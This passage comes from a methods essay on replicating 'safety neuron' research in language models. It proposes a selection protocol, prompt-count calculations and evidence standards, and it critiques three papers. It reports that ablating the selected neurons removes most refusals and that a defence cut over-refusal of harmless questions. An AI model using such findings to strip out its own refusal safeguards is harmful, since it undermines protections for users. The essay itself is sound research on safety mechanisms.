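6. Select the units, once. Record the scores of all units, including those that missed the cut-off.
7. Measure the selected units again on the confirmation set. Record the average difference before and after, separately for each source.
8. Repeat the selection on bootstrap samples and on a new source. Record how often each unit makes the list, and the overlap corrected for chance.
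9. Repeat the selection on retrained and fine-tuned models. Record the overlap next to the figure for two prompt samples on one unchanged model.
10. Change the units and test the model on confirmation prompts. Record refusals of harmful prompts, harmless prompts and lookalikes, general ability, and the same figures for random controls.
11. Publish all of this, including the tests that failed. Record which of the four claims remain open.

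The team runs the nulls before selecting neurons so that it can fix a faulty pipeline without knowing which neurons the fix will favour. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that several nulls need at most one pass through the model. Retraining in step 9 takes the most compute, and a group without enough can skip it and limit the claim to one model.

### How many prompts a study needs

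With n prompts a side, the reliability ratio from the earlier formula can be written as

$$R(n)=\frac{n}{n+c},\qquad c=\frac{2s^2}{t^2}$$

where c is the number of prompts a side at which noise makes up half the variance in measured differences. A pilot gives c directly, so the researcher doesn't need to know s or t.

Take a pilot with 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, split into halves of 50 a side. In the running example, the neurons' differences on the two halves would have a correlation of about 0.692, which is the reliability ratio for 50 prompts a side. Therefore

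$$c=50\times\frac{1-0.692}{0.692}\approx22.2$$

The next step is to find the reliability ratio that gives the target overlap. Let X and Y be a neuron's standardized differences in two separate studies. If they are normally distributed, their correlation is R(n), and the share of one study's list that reappears in the other is

$$\text{share}=\frac{P(X>z \text{ and } Y>z)}{P(X>z)}$$

with z = 1.645 for the top 5 per cent. Standard software can solve this for R, and then n = cR/(1 − R).

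| Share of the list selected again | Pairwise Jaccard | Reliability ratio needed | Prompts per side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.54 | 0.932 | about 300 |
| 80% | 0.67 | 0.970 | about 720 |
| 90% | 0.82 | 0.993 | about 3,000 |

Halving the turnover from 20 to 10 per cent takes about four times as many prompts. The pilot data can also be used to test the assumption of normality. If the assumption holds, the top 5 per cent from the pilot's two halves should share about 38 per cent of their neurons. If they share many more, the network may contain a distinct group of strong neurons, and a smaller study would be enough to find it.

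When prompts cluster by category of harm, the two halves of the pilot should contain different categories. Otherwise the calculation will miss a limit on reliability that adding prompts within the same categories can't remove. Suppose the intraclass correlation is 0.2 and both prompt sets cover 40 categories. Even with unlimited prompts in each category, an error variance of 2 × 0.2/40 = 0.01 remains. The reliability ratio then can't exceed 0.09/(0.09 + 0.01) = 0.90, and two studies with different categories would share at most 64 per cent of their lists. A team can either add categories or limit its claim to the 40 it has.

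### What each claim needs

| Claim | Minimum evidence | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| The units differ on these prompts | A test that corrects for the number of units and for clustered prompts, plus shuffled labels | Shuffled labels produce scores as high |
| They differ on harmful requests in general | The same direction of difference on new sources and categories, with matched prompts and lookalikes | The difference vanishes on a new source, or harmless lookalikes produce the same activity |
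| They cause refusal | Changing the units changes refusal on new prompts more than changing random units does, with little damage to other abilities | Random units, changed by as much, have the same effect |
| Refusal happens in these units and nowhere else | The model cannot refuse without them, other abilities don't need them, and a search elsewhere finds no substitute | One separate set that also produces refusal |

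Some of these tests need a numerical threshold for whether a unit set passes. The thresholds below are proposals, and another team might reasonably choose others.

- **Two samples of prompts from the same sources should select 80 per cent of the same units.** About 720 prompts a side would achieve this in the running example, and public prompt collections are large enough to supply them.
- **On a new source, the units should keep at least half of their difference after shrinkage.** Shrinkage has already removed the winner's curse, so a larger loss suggests that most of the contrast came from the original source.
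- **An intervention should beat 20 layer-matched random sets.** As with the nulls, 20 are enough for a p-value just under 0.05.
- **A claim about retrained models should rest on at least five training runs.** A neuron with an even chance of selection in each run would make all five lists only 3 per cent of the time.

For the last claim no threshold is needed, since a single counterexample is enough.

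### Three published claims

The table applies these requirements to the main experiments in three papers.

| | Chen and colleagues | Zhao and colleagues (2025) | *Tripwire* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differ on these prompts | Not tested: compares two models | Not tested: no harmless prompts | Shown |
| Differ on harmful requests in general | Partly: activations predict harmful answers on other collections | Not tested in English; lists differ between languages | Indirect evidence from the detector |
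| Cause refusal | Shown for safer answers | Shown, with a weak control | Sufficient, but no random control |
| Nowhere else | Not claimed | Claimed, but the paper's own results contradict it | Not claimed |
| Same list with new prompts | Not tested | Not tested within a language | Not tested |
| Same list after retraining | Over 95% in five runs, with restricted training | Not tested | Not tested |

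None of the papers measures the selected neurons again on new harmful and harmless prompts, which would directly test the second claim. *Tripwire* comes closest. Zhao and colleagues trained its detector on the prompts they had used to select the neurons, then tested it on attacks built from AdvBench and on ordinary chat questions. In Llama-3.1-8B, letting the detector decide when to intervene cut refusals of ordinary questions from 31.3 to 3.1 per cent, while attacks still succeeded only 0.5 per cent of the time. The neurons together must therefore carry information that separates the two kinds of prompt. But attack prompts differ from chat questions in many ways besides harm, so harmless prompts that resemble the attacks would have been a harder test.

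The evidence that the neurons influence refusal is better, and all three papers provide some. Zhao and colleagues (2025) found that removing the selected neurons eliminated most refusals in three models, while removing random neurons made little difference. Removing the selected neurons also lowered average scores on exam and maths questions by one to three percentage points, roughly one point more than removing random ones. The test prompts came from different collections than the selection prompts, which also strengthens the evidence. The random sets had as many neurons as the selected set, but the paper does not describe matching them by layer or type of unit, and most of the selected neurons were in attention layers.

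Chen and colleagues chose the number of neurons partly by looking at the outcome. They settled on 20,000 after finding that copying about that many brought the model close to full safety on BeaverTails, a collection of harmful questions. Using the earlier calculation, copying recovered an average of 93 per cent of the safety gain on BeaverTails and 80 per cent on the three collections that had no part in the choice. The collections may simply differ in difficulty, but 80 per cent is the fairer summary. Choosing 20,000 also determined how rare safety neurons appeared to be in the first version of the paper. *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment*, the 2025 conference version, again gives a figure of about 5 per cent of neurons in its abstract.

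Chen and colleagues also ran a useful negative control. They trained Llama-2-7B on seven sets of preference data and ranked the neurons for each. The safety ranking was much more similar to the helpfulness ranking than to the rankings for reasoning and information extraction, so the neurons the score picks depend on the training.

In *Tripwire*, Zhao and colleagues deploy their defence in two ways. One holds the chosen neurons at fixed values while the model runs, and the other writes those values permanently into the weights. The paper proves that, without the detector, the two compute exactly the same thing, so they would agree for any set of neurons, including a random one. Zhao and colleagues argue from the consistent results that the choice of neurons must be responsible for the defence, but this agreement is no evidence that these neurons were the right choice.

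Only Zhao and colleagues (2025) make the strongest claim, and their own evidence contradicts it because some of their safety neurons are also foundation neurons. This overlap does not affect the weaker claim that the neurons matter for refusal.

### How other proposals differ

Researchers have proposed several standards for interpretability as a whole, which differ on what should stay the same when someone repeats a study. Méloux and colleagues focus on the list of components. They tentatively suggest a minimum of 0.8 for the overlap between bootstrap samples, and they want every paper to report how much the components' performance varies. They also want researchers to vary the settings and the strength of the intervention, and to disclose when a result appears only under particular settings.

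In the running example, an overlap of 0.8 would take about 2,400 prompts per side. Whether a method passes also depends on what the researcher varies. Behrouzi and colleagues' probes passed on average with a new harmful dataset but not with new seeds, although two Llama models still reached 90.5 and 87.6 per cent overlap with new seeds. They attribute the lower seed overlap mainly to redundant neurons and neurons near the threshold. That is plausible, and publishing how often each neuron was selected would test it.

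*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting all the explanations that fit equally well instead of choosing one. A search that finds one or the other of two interchangeable sets fails by the Jaccard standard, though a report naming both sets would be correct. Méloux and colleagues accept that interchangeable sets may cause instability in the lists, but they note that noise near a cut-off can look the same.

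*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also gives two reasons why several explanations can fit. Methods that predict from activations often have too little information to choose between explanations, which researchers can address by allowing fewer kinds of explanation. Methods that intervene on the network can encounter real redundancy, in which case researchers need more varied interventions.

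*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on the internal workings of neural networks, proposes the broadest standard. It has five criteria for a finding: whether its scores match the measured effects of interventions, how much of the behaviour it explains, how stable it is, whether it is causal, and whether people can understand and use it. Stability includes agreement across seeds, sensitivity to settings, and whether an intervention has the same effect on reworded prompts. Intervening on a set of neurons can have the same effect across rewordings even if a new search would select different neurons.

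Barez and colleagues define sufficiency much more strictly than Eswar and colleagues do. They replace the activity of everything outside the set with reference values and check whether the behaviour survives. Chen and colleagues' experiment would not meet this definition, because the rest of the model kept working normally when they copied activations into it. Probably no small set of feed-forward neurons could meet it, because a model needs most of its other parts to write a sentence. The review itself notes that a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once.

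Barez and colleagues measure specificity by dividing an intervention's effect on the target behaviour by the sum of its effects on the target and a set of control behaviours. The result depends on the number of controls. If an intervention has an effect of 10 on refusal and 1 on each control, its specificity is 0.67 with five controls and 0.33 with twenty. A comparison with random sets doesn't have this problem, and the review recommends such a comparison for its tests of necessity and sufficiency.

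Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, questions whether lists of components are the right thing to compare between models. The paper describes five ways a mechanism can be the same in two models: its parts may do the same job, appear at the same point in training, sit at a similar depth, connect to other parts in the same way, or occupy a similar region of the space of weights or activations. A claim might hold in one way but not another, so a paper should specify which it means.

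None of these proposals includes a separate step for remeasuring the selected units on new prompts, although that is the simplest protection against the winner's curse. Méloux and colleagues do suggest that future methods use shrinkage to produce more stable scores.

### Objections

Researchers doing exploratory work can't fix the score and k before they know what the data look like. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* allows for this by exempting work that generates hypotheses instead of testing them. The exemption is reasonable as long as an exploratory paper presents its neurons as candidates and claims only that they differ on the prompts used. It is harder to justify once a developer freezes those neurons in a product. Setting aside one source of prompts at the start takes very little effort and makes a later test possible.

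A developer may object that a defence only needs to block attacks and leave the model useful, whether or not its neurons deserve to be called safety neurons. This is largely right for selective tuning and for a monitor that performs well on new prompts, neither of which needs evidence for the strongest claim. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues, however, that a benchmark of usefulness can still mislead if nobody tests against a null or reports the uncertainty. Comparison with a random set of neurons of the same size also has a practical use, because if the random set works equally well, the developer can skip the search for safety neurons. The objection is weak for freezing, since a short test after fine-tuning can't cover all the later training that the frozen neurons are supposed to withstand.

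**Unit identity may be the wrong thing to replicate.** Trott's evidence for this comes from attention heads that look at the immediately preceding token. The study followed nine training runs at each of four sizes of Pythia, a public family of small language models, and recorded the strongest such head at 16 points in training. In nearly every run these heads emerged after about 1,000 steps, or roughly two billion tokens, and one curve fitted to all the runs explained 95 per cent of the variation. The heads' positions in the network were much less consistent. Taking the strongest head makes agreement easier, since a model has to contain only one such head. The study measured what the heads attend to but did not test their effect on the model's output.

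Safety-neuron papers disagree even about roughly how deep in the model these neurons are. In Llama-2-7B, Zhao and colleagues (2025) attribute safety to neurons in the first several layers, whereas the numbers in *Tripwire* peak around layers 12 to 16. Zhao and colleagues include attention layers and use a different score, so both papers may be right about the neurons they selected. If so, "safety neuron" means different things in the two papers.

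The objection therefore holds for separately pretrained models, where researchers should compare what the units do, how deep in the network they are, and what effect changing them has. Within one model and its fine-tuned versions, it still matters which neurons they are, because a developer has to specify which neurons to freeze.

Teams can game fixed thresholds. A team can raise its overlap without collecting new data by selecting a larger share of neurons. In the running example with 200 prompts a side, the Jaccard overlap is 0.47 for the top 5 per cent of neurons and 0.75 for the top half. Kuncheva's index corrects for chance but still rises from 0.62 to 0.71. Using prompts that closely resemble one another raises the overlap too. A team can also look more robust by testing fewer settings, because the review's measure of sensitivity to settings depends on the gap between the best and worst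 results. If results differ only by normally distributed noise, the expected gap is 1.7 standard deviations for three settings and 4.1 for thirty.

Barez and colleagues acknowledge that thresholds may lack a theoretical basis and will need calibration against experience. Publishing the scores of all units weakens the incentive to game the thresholds, because readers can then recalculate the overlap at any k. Having a second group hold the confirmation prompts and run the confirmation test gives stronger protection. The 2007 criteria for genetic replication also list independent data as preferable. For neurons, the second group would need only the model and the list, and the test would take an afternoon.
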